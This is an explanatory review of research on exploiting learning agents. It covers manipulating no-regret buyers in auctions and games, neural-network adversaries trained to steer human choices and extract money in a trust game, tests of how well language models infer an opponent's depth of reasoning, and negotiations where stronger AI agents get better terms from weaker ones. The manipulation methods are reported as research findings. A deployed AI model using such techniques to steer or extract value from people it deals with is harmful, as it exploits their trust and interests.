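Computer scientists judge such learners by their regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned by using the best single action in every round. If r(a, t) is what action a would have earned in round t, and a_t is the action the learner took, then

regret = max over a of Σ_t [r(a, t) − r(a_t, t)]

Regret is measured with the other side's moves held fixed. A learning rule is called "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other side does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that only a learner that randomises can achieve this. If the other side can predict the learner's action, it can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

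Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret rule. In a simple version, every action starts with a weight of 1, and its weight doubles each time it would have succeeded. The learner picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. If one of two actions would have succeeded three times and the other once, their weights are 8 and 2, so the learner picks the first action 80% of the time.

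Multiplicative weights and most other standard no-regret rules are also mean-based, meaning the learner almost never picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied how much a seller could earn from a buyer who learns this way. The question matters in practice because earlier research had found that bidding for ads on the search engine Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

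### Free samples, then overcharging

In one of their examples, a seller offers an item in every round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. Over 1,200 rounds, a fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 would each earn the seller 300, and the items are worth 600 to the buyer in total.

The buyer can bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item at the price the seller has set for that round. The seller sets the price at 0 for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the rest. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value the item can have.

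| Value of the item | Share of rounds | Gain per purchase, rounds 1–600 | Loss per purchase, rounds 601–1,200 | Keeps buying until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 50% | 1/4 | 3/4 | round 800 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 1/2 | 1/2 | the end |
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 0 | the end |

When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer builds up a surplus during the free rounds and then loses it over the second half of the game. The total for bidding 1 reaches zero only at the end, so the buyer never has a reason to switch. The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 after that, when the buyer buys half the time. Its total revenue of 400 is a third more than any fixed price would bring.

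The buyer gains 150. If it had stopped overpaying when the price rose, it would have kept 300, and the seller would have collected at most 150 from the same schedule. By the test used here, the seller has exploited the buyer. Yet the buyer has no regret. For example, when the item was worth 1/2, the buyer broke even, as it would have by never buying.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can earn much more by offering more bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods. Against any mean-based buyer, the seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to the item's full value to the buyer, apart from a term that becomes negligible over many rounds. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know what the buyer thinks the item is worth. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions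 with several such buyers.

Full extraction requires a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never does this, the seller can still profit by lowering its minimum price over time. In the example, the seller can demand 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and accept 1/4 after that, with winners paying what they bid. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid builds up a lead in the first 400 rounds that the 1/4 bid never closes. The seller earns 350.

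The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. Braverman and colleagues point out that continuing to overpay is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the schedule.

### The same trick in other games

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended the analysis from auctions to two-player games in general. Under mild assumptions, an agent can earn almost its commitment value per round against any no-regret learner by playing its commitment strategy every time, because the learner eventually settles on the best response. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, the agent can sometimes earn more.

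The following version of their example uses 0.1 for one small payoff. The agent chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the agent's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent would like to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the agent loses 2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whichever column the learner picks. So its commitment value is 0.

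Now suppose the agent plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always picks the column with the highest total. Apart from the very first round, when the totals are tied, the game goes like this:

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice | Agent's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
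| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

Middle is the best response throughout the second half, but its total payoff fell so low in the first half that it needs all 500 rounds to recover. In the meantime the learner plays right, and the agent averages 0.9 a round instead of 0. The learner earns 0, the same as it would have earned by always playing the best single column, so its regret is zero.

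The agent can fix this schedule in advance, without watching the learner, but the best schedule is harder to find. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's totals as a state that the agent steers with its moves, and they left open how to find the best sequence of moves. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, notes that later researchers proved that finding even a near-optimal manipulation of multiplicative weights is NP-hard.

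### Swap regret

The learner in this example would do better to ask a more specific question: "In the rounds when I played right, should I have played something else?" Swap regret measures how much a learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it used it:

swap regret = max over π of Σ_t [r(π(a_t), t) − r(a_t, t)]

Here π is a rule such as "play middle instead of right, and change nothing else". The agent played bottom in all 450 rounds where the learner played right, so middle would have earned the learner 1 each time. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

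Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret escapes the trap because it tracks results separately for each action it takes. When it switches to right, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays right. Middle's old losses don't count in that record, so middle soon looks better and the learner switches to it.

Deng and colleagues prove that no agent can average more than its commitment value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The commitment value is the most the agent can earn from any mix of moves when the learner best responds to it. If the learner has no swap regret, each action it chooses is a best response, or very nearly so, to the mix of moves the agent made in the rounds where the learner chose that action. The agent's average in those rounds therefore can't exceed its commitment value. Because this holds for each of the learner's actions,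 it holds for the whole game.

Against a learner that keeps swap regret low, an agent can do no better in the long run than to play its commitment strategy every round, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) observes. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse: for any learning rule that doesn't keep swap regret low, there is a game in which an agent can beat its commitment value by a lasting margin. Ordinary no-regret learning prevents this only in special cases, such as games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or where the learner has just two actions.

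This protection doesn't remove the advantage of committing first. In the earlier example of two competing firms, a firm that always produced 6 units would still lead a learner with no swap regret to produce only 3. The agent can also gain a lot from a learner's small remaining regret. Hartline gives a game in which the learner can earn ε by choosing right or give the agent 1 by choosing left, and the agent's commitment value is 0. If ε is 0.01, a learner that chooses left half the time has an average regret of 0.005 but gives the agent an average of 0.5 a round.

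### Which learning rules resist manipulation

In auctions and bargaining, players have private information or make several moves in sequence, and researchers have proposed several definitions of swap regret for such games. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduced one called profile swap regret and proved that a learner in a two-player game of this kind resists manipulation if and only if it keeps its profile swap regret low. They also found an efficient learning rule that keeps it low, even though calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard.

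In auctions, a simpler change can be enough to protect the buyer. In the free-samples example, the buyer stops buying at round 800 when the item is worth 1/4 but continues when it is worth 1/2. Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer that also compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as if the item were worth less to it. In the long run, the seller can't earn more from this buyer than it would by charging the best fixed price.

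Zhao shows that the learning rule doesn't have to change. The buyer can represent its strategy as the share of its possible values that goes with each bid, with higher values never getting lower bids. It then learns from how a small change in each share would have affected its payoff. If every bidder does this, any no-regret rule, including multiplicative weights, holds the seller's average revenue to that of the best single-round auction. The result covers auctions of one item per round in which raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

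A learner can be exploited even if it does well over every stretch of the game, which might seem to protect it from the two-phase trick. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, describe this for projected gradient ascent, a rule that has low regret on every stretch. In a game with three actions a side, an agent could earn 1/2 a round against it, compared with a commitment value of 1/3, by changing its action each time the learner had settled entirely on one action.

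Budgets make it harder to protect a learner from manipulation, because it must decide how much to spend now without knowing whether better opportunities will come later. As a result, no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent. Fikioris and colleagues designed a budgeted learner that forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions and best-responds to those forecasts. They proved that no opponent can gain by manipulating it. It also does nearly as well as its budget allows whenever the opponent's behaviour stays stable for long enough.

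Protection is also harder when one agent faces several learners, such as a marketplace owner dealing with many sellers' pricing programs. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each has no swap regret. They construct a set of learning rules that protects the sellers when all of them follow it, but the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that in general games no set of efficient rules can combine this protection with no regret, unless Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently.

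### Training an adversary on human choices

These theorems describe learners whose rules the agent knows, at least roughly. People don't come with a published rule, but an agent can estimate one from data. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an early demonstration in three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from that person's history.
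2. They trained a second program, the adversary, by letting it play against the first network many times. The adversary earned a reward when the simulated person did what it was meant to induce.
3. They tested the adversary on new people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) supplied the data on 484 people from which the network learned. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from two equally rewarded squares.

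In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square early on. Once the simulated person had settled there, it placed the other square's rewards where the person was unlikely to find them. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

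This shows that the adversary could steer people, but not that it exploited them. Its goal was to influence which square they chose, and it gained nothing from the rewards they missed.

The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and had no access to participants' responses. After training on a network fitted to 770 people, it caused an average of 11.7 errors among 139 new participants, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This comparison covers only people who made fewer than 32 errors. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to make errors, but spread them out enough that people couldn't prepare for them.

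The third task was the ten-round trust game described earlier, with people as investors and the adversary as the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 232 people who had received random repayments. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. They trained a second, fair adversary to equalise the two sides' earnings and tested it on 155. The first adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary, and the fair adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than the other two.

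The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, especially after a low investment, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. In Hula and colleagues' model, a trustee behaves in much the same way when it considers what the investor is inferring about it. The adversary learned this strategy without explicitly representing the investor's beliefs. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple rule such as "repay half for five rounds, then keep everything", so it is hard to tell how much its training added.

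Later work has concentrated on the two-square task. Dan and Loewenstein had launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice could steer people better than general psychological principles. The results appear in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. In *Towards Choice Engineering*, Loewenstein reports that the model-based approach was the most effective. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports 3,521 participants and describes an entry that relied on people's liking for patterns. The entry rewarded choices of the target at regular but gradually lengthening intervals, and suspended the pattern when the participant chose the other side. These experiments strengthen the evidence that a program can steer simple choices, but they don't test whether it can profit at a person's expense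 in a negotiation.

### Why no estimate of depth is needed

To exploit a counterpart, an agent needs to predict how it will respond to different moves, but doesn't need to know why. Against a mean-based learner, the running totals are enough. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used the internal state of the fitted network, which summarised a person's history in a few numbers. The network had ten units for the two-square task and three for the trust game, according to the paper's supplement. The adversary can treat two people identically if they have the same history and will respond in the same way, even if one is reasoning two steps ahead and the other is following a habit.

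An agent can also learn such predictions from a library of past games. Cheng and Tang (2021), in *To be a fast adaptive learner*, trained an agent to look up earlier games that resembled the current one and use them to predict its opponent's next moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it outscored strategies it had never met by about 1.12 points a round. A similar agent that used only the current game's history outscored them by 1.09, so most of the advantage came from learning to respond to the opponent's recent moves.

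This approach avoids guessing what a level-0 player does, but it needs far more data than a few opening moves, and its predictions don't transfer well to a different kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of each action's value after every reward. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The success rate of the adversary trained against that network fell further, from 76.4% against the network to 55.2% against Q-learning.

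Even with the right kind of learner, an adversary can push people into situations that were rare in the training data, where the network's predictions are less reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem, but their adversary still did worse against real people in the two-square task (70%) than against the network (76.4%). They suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may also have contributed to the gap.

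## How well language models read an opponent's depth

Researchers built most of the exploiting agents described so far for one task, and either gave them a list of possible opponents or trained them on recorded play. A language model that negotiates or trades usually gets only a verbal description of the rules and has to infer how its counterpart reasons. Several groups have tested how well models do this by having them play against programs with a preset depth of reasoning.

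### Two games against programs of known depth

Sohail and colleagues ran their models between August and October 2025. Their first game was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. People and models always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a program that tracked the employee's habits and allowed for how the employee would react to the program's past choices.

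People averaged about 27 points a round. The models' averages depended heavily on whether the prompt asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

| Model | Asked only to choose | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

The low scorers were easy to predict. Without the instruction to predict first, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%. Predicting first raised all three models' scores, even though only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse, yet Gemini's score rose by over 50%. The higher-scoring groups all switched more often between working and shirking. Against an opponent that punishes predictable play, a model can score higher by becoming harder to predict,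 without learning anything about the opponent's depth.

The second game, rock-paper-scissors, tests adaptation more directly. The opponent was a program at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, and each win scored 1 and each loss −1. GPT-5 outscored the 172 people and both versions of DeepSeek against every level. The groups also responded differently as the opponent got deeper:

| Player | Change in average payoff per round for each extra level |
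|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.057 |
| People | −0.032 |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict first | −0.116 |
| DeepSeek | −0.233 |

Over a 40-round match, GPT-5 gained about 2.3 points for each extra level of depth in its opponent, while people lost about 1.3. A deeper program uses a longer rule to derive its move from the recent history, but the rule is still fixed, so a player that can work through it can beat the program.

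To check whether GPT-5 was reading its opponents' depth, Sohail and colleagues used CHASE, the belief-tracking model described earlier, to estimate what each player believed about its opponent. Against all three programs, GPT-5 played one level above the opponent more often than at any other level. People did this clearly against level 0, partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted, but weaker evidence that it scored well because it read its opponents' depth. Runs in which GPT-5 chose the right level more often didn't score significantly higher. An alternative to CHASE, with a simpler way of gaining confidence in each level, also explained GPT-5's choices better once the comparison penalised complexity. The contest with people was uneven too, because the models' prompts listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose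 within three seconds.

### Opponents up to level 9

Zhang and Sarkar tested four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) against much deeper opponents, in four games designed so that each level of reasoning makes a different move. Three of them, the modified 11–20 game, the demand game over a prize of 20 and the five-player ring game, appeared earlier. The fourth is an all-pay auction, in which two players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, or each player gets 6 if they tie. A level-0 player bids 0, and each further level bids 1 more.

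In one version of the test, the prompt gave the opponent's level, and in the other, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. Zhang and Sarkar marked an answer as correct if it was exactly one level above the opponent. The table gives the range across the four models, using the least noisy set of past moves. The last column, calculated from the published rules, shows how a player would have scored if it knew exactly how often the opponent made each move and always chose the best-paying reply.

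| Game | Level given | Level inferred from past moves | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 80% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0% |

When the prompt gave the level, three of the models were right between 71% and 92.5% of the time in every game. Sonnet was right 41–54% of the time, but came within one level in at least 91% of trials. Another model extracted the numbers each model wrote while working up from level 0. Nearly all of Sonnet's steps were correct best responses, but it often took the wrong number of them. For example, against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, a player that stops one step early picks 60 instead of 58.

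Sonnet's errors began above level 3, where the prompts also changed. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a deeply strategic thinker", but gave deeper ones a number with a definition. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording and depth.

Zhang and Sarkar concluded that accuracy fell sharply and unevenly when models had to infer the opponent's level. Much of that fall may come from the scoring. The opponent's past moves included mistakes, but the answer scored as correct was the best reply to an opponent that never made any.

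In the all-pay auction, a level-1 opponent bid 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% and 3 about 7%. The marked answer, 2, earned 7.4 on average, but a bid of 3 earned 8.1 because it also beat the bids of 2. In the demand game, a level-1 opponent demanded 19 in only 41% of cases and a little less in most of the others. The marked answer, 18, earned 5.9, while a demand of 15 earned 10.5.

The same problem affects the deepest opponent in the modified 11–20 game. The answer marked correct against level 9 was 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to level 0. As calculated earlier, undercutting a level-9 opponent earns more than choosing 70 only if the opponent has a more than 83% chance of playing the predicted number. Here the chance was 76%, so choosing 70 earned 70 points, while choosing 50 had an expected score of about 68.

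The perfect player's scores follow the same order as the models', from the modified 11–20 game down to the demand game. In the auction, the models came within one level of the marked answer in 77.5–89.5% of trials, and the perfect player would have done so in 90%. Scores below 3% in the demand game are therefore poor evidence that the models misread their opponents. But the high scores in other games don't show that the models read depth, because a model can reply well to 30 past moves by counting them. The best sign of reasoning in levels comes from the ring game, where all four models matched the marked answers more often than the perfect player would have. They seem to have followed the chain of levels even when it earned them fewer points.

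All four models scored higher in trials where their written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. Thinking about the opponent's beliefs may help, but the marking favoured reasoning in levels over counting, so there would have been some difference even if it didn't.

### Small models that hold one level

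*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes language models as static players, which keep one level of reasoning for a whole game. This seems to conflict with GPT-5's results, but the paper covers only Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each size concentrated on one or two numbers. Guesses mostly got lower as the models got larger, but the largest model chose 44.4 at every randomness setting, which is shallower than a level-1 player's 33.3.

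The evidence that these models don't adapt comes mainly from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token a player contributes pays 0.4 to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group gains. People start by contributing around half their tokens and cut back by about 0.9 tokens a round. The Qwen models' average contributions instead rose slightly, whatever the model's size. Even when the prompt identified the last round, where contributing can't encourage anyone to reciprocate, the largest model kept contributing in almost every setting.

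The paper concludes that the models recall a level that suits the type of game rather than working one out from the play. Steady contributions could also come from a model trained to be cooperative, and the instruction-tuned versions did start with higher contributions than the untuned ones. The two companies that skipped servicing their machine presented the same difficulty, because different aims and planning horizons led to the same choice. The largest model could also respond to the other players when the prompt gave their average contribution. It contributed more when that average was higher, at about the rate people do.

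The paper notes that stronger models in another benchmark do stop contributing in the last round. Its findings may still describe the small, cheap models that some companies run as agents, but such findings quickly become outdated. Qwen 3.6 27B, which is newer and slightly smaller than the largest model in this study, was right 83.5–92.5% of the time in Zhang and Sarkar's games when the prompt gave the opponent's level.

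### Using a belief and inferring one

Two studies that include models newer than GPT-5 help distinguish winning from reading the opponent. One of them, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026), compared models with 411 people in 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Some of these programs followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat these rule-based programs more often than people did, although neither people nor models could exploit the most complex one.

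Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people. The researchers caution that such programs may not match what happens inside a player. The opponents also differed in how complex their patterns were, not in how deeply they reasoned, so the result shows that the models were good at finding patterns.

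Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider, and the hider wins by choosing the other. The opponents were programs that learned from the model's moves, and the deeper ones also modelled how another player learns. Since the researchers could read each program's exact beliefs, they could test three skills separately, using recorded matches:

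- **Following known rules.** Given the opponent's rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the opponent's chance of choosing each place almost exactly in 96% of 54 cases.
- **Using a correct belief.** When the prompt supplied the opponent's true belief about the other player, GPT-5.4 chose the better place in 96% of decisions, up from 67% without it.
- **Inferring a belief from play.** Without the rules, its estimates of what the opponent believed had more than twice the error of always answering "50%".

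These tests were small, and the first two used only six matches each. But the gap between the last two skills is large, and an agent needs the last one to exploit a stranger.

GPT-5's success in rock-paper-scissors doesn't contradict this. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its choices, while Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's. Xie and colleagues also used a game with only two possible moves, so three levels of reasoning can't all predict different moves in the same round, and even an ideal observer would need more rounds to tell them apart.

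Xie and colleagues also found that a model can learn to play better without learning to read its opponent. After they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on examples of good moves, it went from losing an average of 13.5 points per 50-round match to winning 2.3 when it played as seeker against the deepest opponent in its training. Models trained this way still estimated the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess would.

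### Familiar games and fixed prompts

Many of these games have been in textbooks and research papers for decades, so a model may recall a solution instead of working one out. Zhang and Sarkar cite two 2026 studies that suggest this happens. In one, performance fell sharply when random payoff tables replaced well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after the payoffs had changed.

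Researchers have tried to guard against this in different ways. Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, which hides the names but not the structure. Zhang and Sarkar changed the payoffs of the 11–20 game so that its published solution no longer worked. In the ring game, where continuing the number pattern gives the wrong answer, three of the four models still answered correctly 71–87% of the time when the prompt gave the level.

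Recalling published results is a bigger problem for testing a model's reasoning than for using the model as an agent. A model that has read that many people guess around 33 or 22 in the two-thirds game starts with a better estimate of how a stranger will play than one that hasn't. But it may mistakenly apply this knowledge to a game that only looks similar.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Adding one instruction raised GPT-4.1's score in the inspection game from well below people's to about the same. Xie and colleagues asked their models to write down the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply before choosing. GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per match from this as a hider against the deepest opponent. The older Qwen 2.5 32B lost between 27 and 32 points per match from it against a simple program that repeats winning moves and changes losing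 ones, though the older tests also differed in other ways. A result from a single prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, and a poor result may be weak evidence of what the model could do with better instructions.

### What people and models expect of each other

The opponents in these experiments were programs, and a person's depth of reasoning may be harder to read. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had language models play one another, and instead has models play the guessing game against people's recorded guesses. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, found that people and models reason differently in inspection games, and called for more research before anyone relies on models to simulate people.

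A player also has to judge a stranger before seeing any moves. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) collected 4,200 guesses from models in the guessing game. Kim told the models that they faced humans, other AI models or AI models like themselves, and the models treated humans as the less rational opponents.

People seem to make a similar assumption. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Their average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models.

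Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. But both models guessed 50, the average guess of a level-0 player.

The students always faced other students first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, they had played several versions of the game before making the guess against people that was compared with their guess against the models. In those sessions alone, the average guesses differed by 4 points instead of 6, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of 0 was similar to that across all four sessions, but fell just short of significance.

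People may not always treat language models differently from human opponents. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of the Colonel Blotto game, in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. People beat the strategies submitted by language models, and they seemed to treat those strategies much like other people's. The paper suggests that people used better-judged rules of thumb of moderate depth, while many models used simpler standard allocations.

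Barak and Costa-Gomes's students lost nothing by overestimating the models, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. Against eight models that each guess 50, however, a student who guessed 0 would lose, because the target would be about 30, which is closer to 50 than to 0.

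## Negotiating agents of unequal strength

Two language models can differ in their arithmetic, patience, readiness to concede, and ability to read an opponent. When the stronger of two negotiating agents gets better terms, any of these differences could be the reason. The advantage is easier to measure than to explain, and one company measured it in a market for its employees' belongings.

### A market run by agents

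In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

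Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know that the models differed, and only after answering a survey did they learn which market counted. The one that counted used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

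People were assigned models at random, so differences in price are unlikely to reflect differences between the people or their belongings. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was.

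The two effects nearly cancel out when both sides have the stronger model. Anthropic estimates that the price is only 23 cents higher when Opus sells to Opus than when Haiku sells to Haiku. But when Opus sells to Haiku, the price is $5.13 higher than when Haiku sells to Opus, about a quarter of the average price. An upgrade's effect on price is therefore mostly to offset the other side's upgrade or exploit the lack of one.

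Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. This complicates the price comparison, which covers only items that sold. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, which would make such losses hard to police. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of them ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. That split could be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real preference.

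Some employees had asked for a friendly negotiator and others for an aggressive one. Items sold by aggressive agents went for about $6 more, but the employees selling them had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference was about $1 and could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price that buyers paid. Employees chose their agents' style themselves, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the rest in other ways.

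Instructions made a clear difference in a much larger experiment. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, then held about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value when they reached a deal. Agents with warmer prompts claimed less per deal but reached deals more often, and they earned more overall in negotiations over several issues. The participants had refined their prompts over several rounds to win a competition, whereas Anthropic's employees in Project Deal gave their instructions in a short interview before trading with colleagues. Project Deal also had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

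### What a weaker agent costs its user

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. To measure what a weak agent costs its user, they started with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models.

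With a weak seller, the sale price fell by about 9.5% on average, and by 14% when the seller was GPT-3.5. With a weak buyer, it rose by about 2%. These figures come from 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect real estate. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. If an item costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 94, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit from 14 to about 5.

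An agent that holds out for a better price can earn less overall because it loses sales. Among the nine models in the full comparison, GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per completed sale but completed few sales. GPT-4.1 struck a better balance between profit per sale and number of sales, and earned the most in total, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games in which up to ten agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or settled a shared budget. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. More capable agents created more total value and took more of it from weaker counterparts. According to the researchers, the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the capability range of current leading models.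 Capability gaps were less disruptive in treaty bargaining than in the other two games.

A stronger partner can increase the total value of a deal but also take a larger share of it. Suppose a deal with an equal partner creates 80 and the weaker agent gets half, or 40. If a stronger partner raises the total to 100 and keeps 60%, the weaker agent still gets 40. It is worse off only if the stronger partner keeps more than 60%. An unequal split therefore doesn't prove that the weaker agent would have done better with an equal partner.

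The same experiments varied how much reasoning a model could write before it replied. Allowing more did not reliably lead to better terms. One might have expected it to help if the stronger agents owed their advantage to working through more steps of "what do they expect me to do", but a model can use the extra reasoning for anything, including checking its sums or justifying a concession.

### Provider, role and type of game

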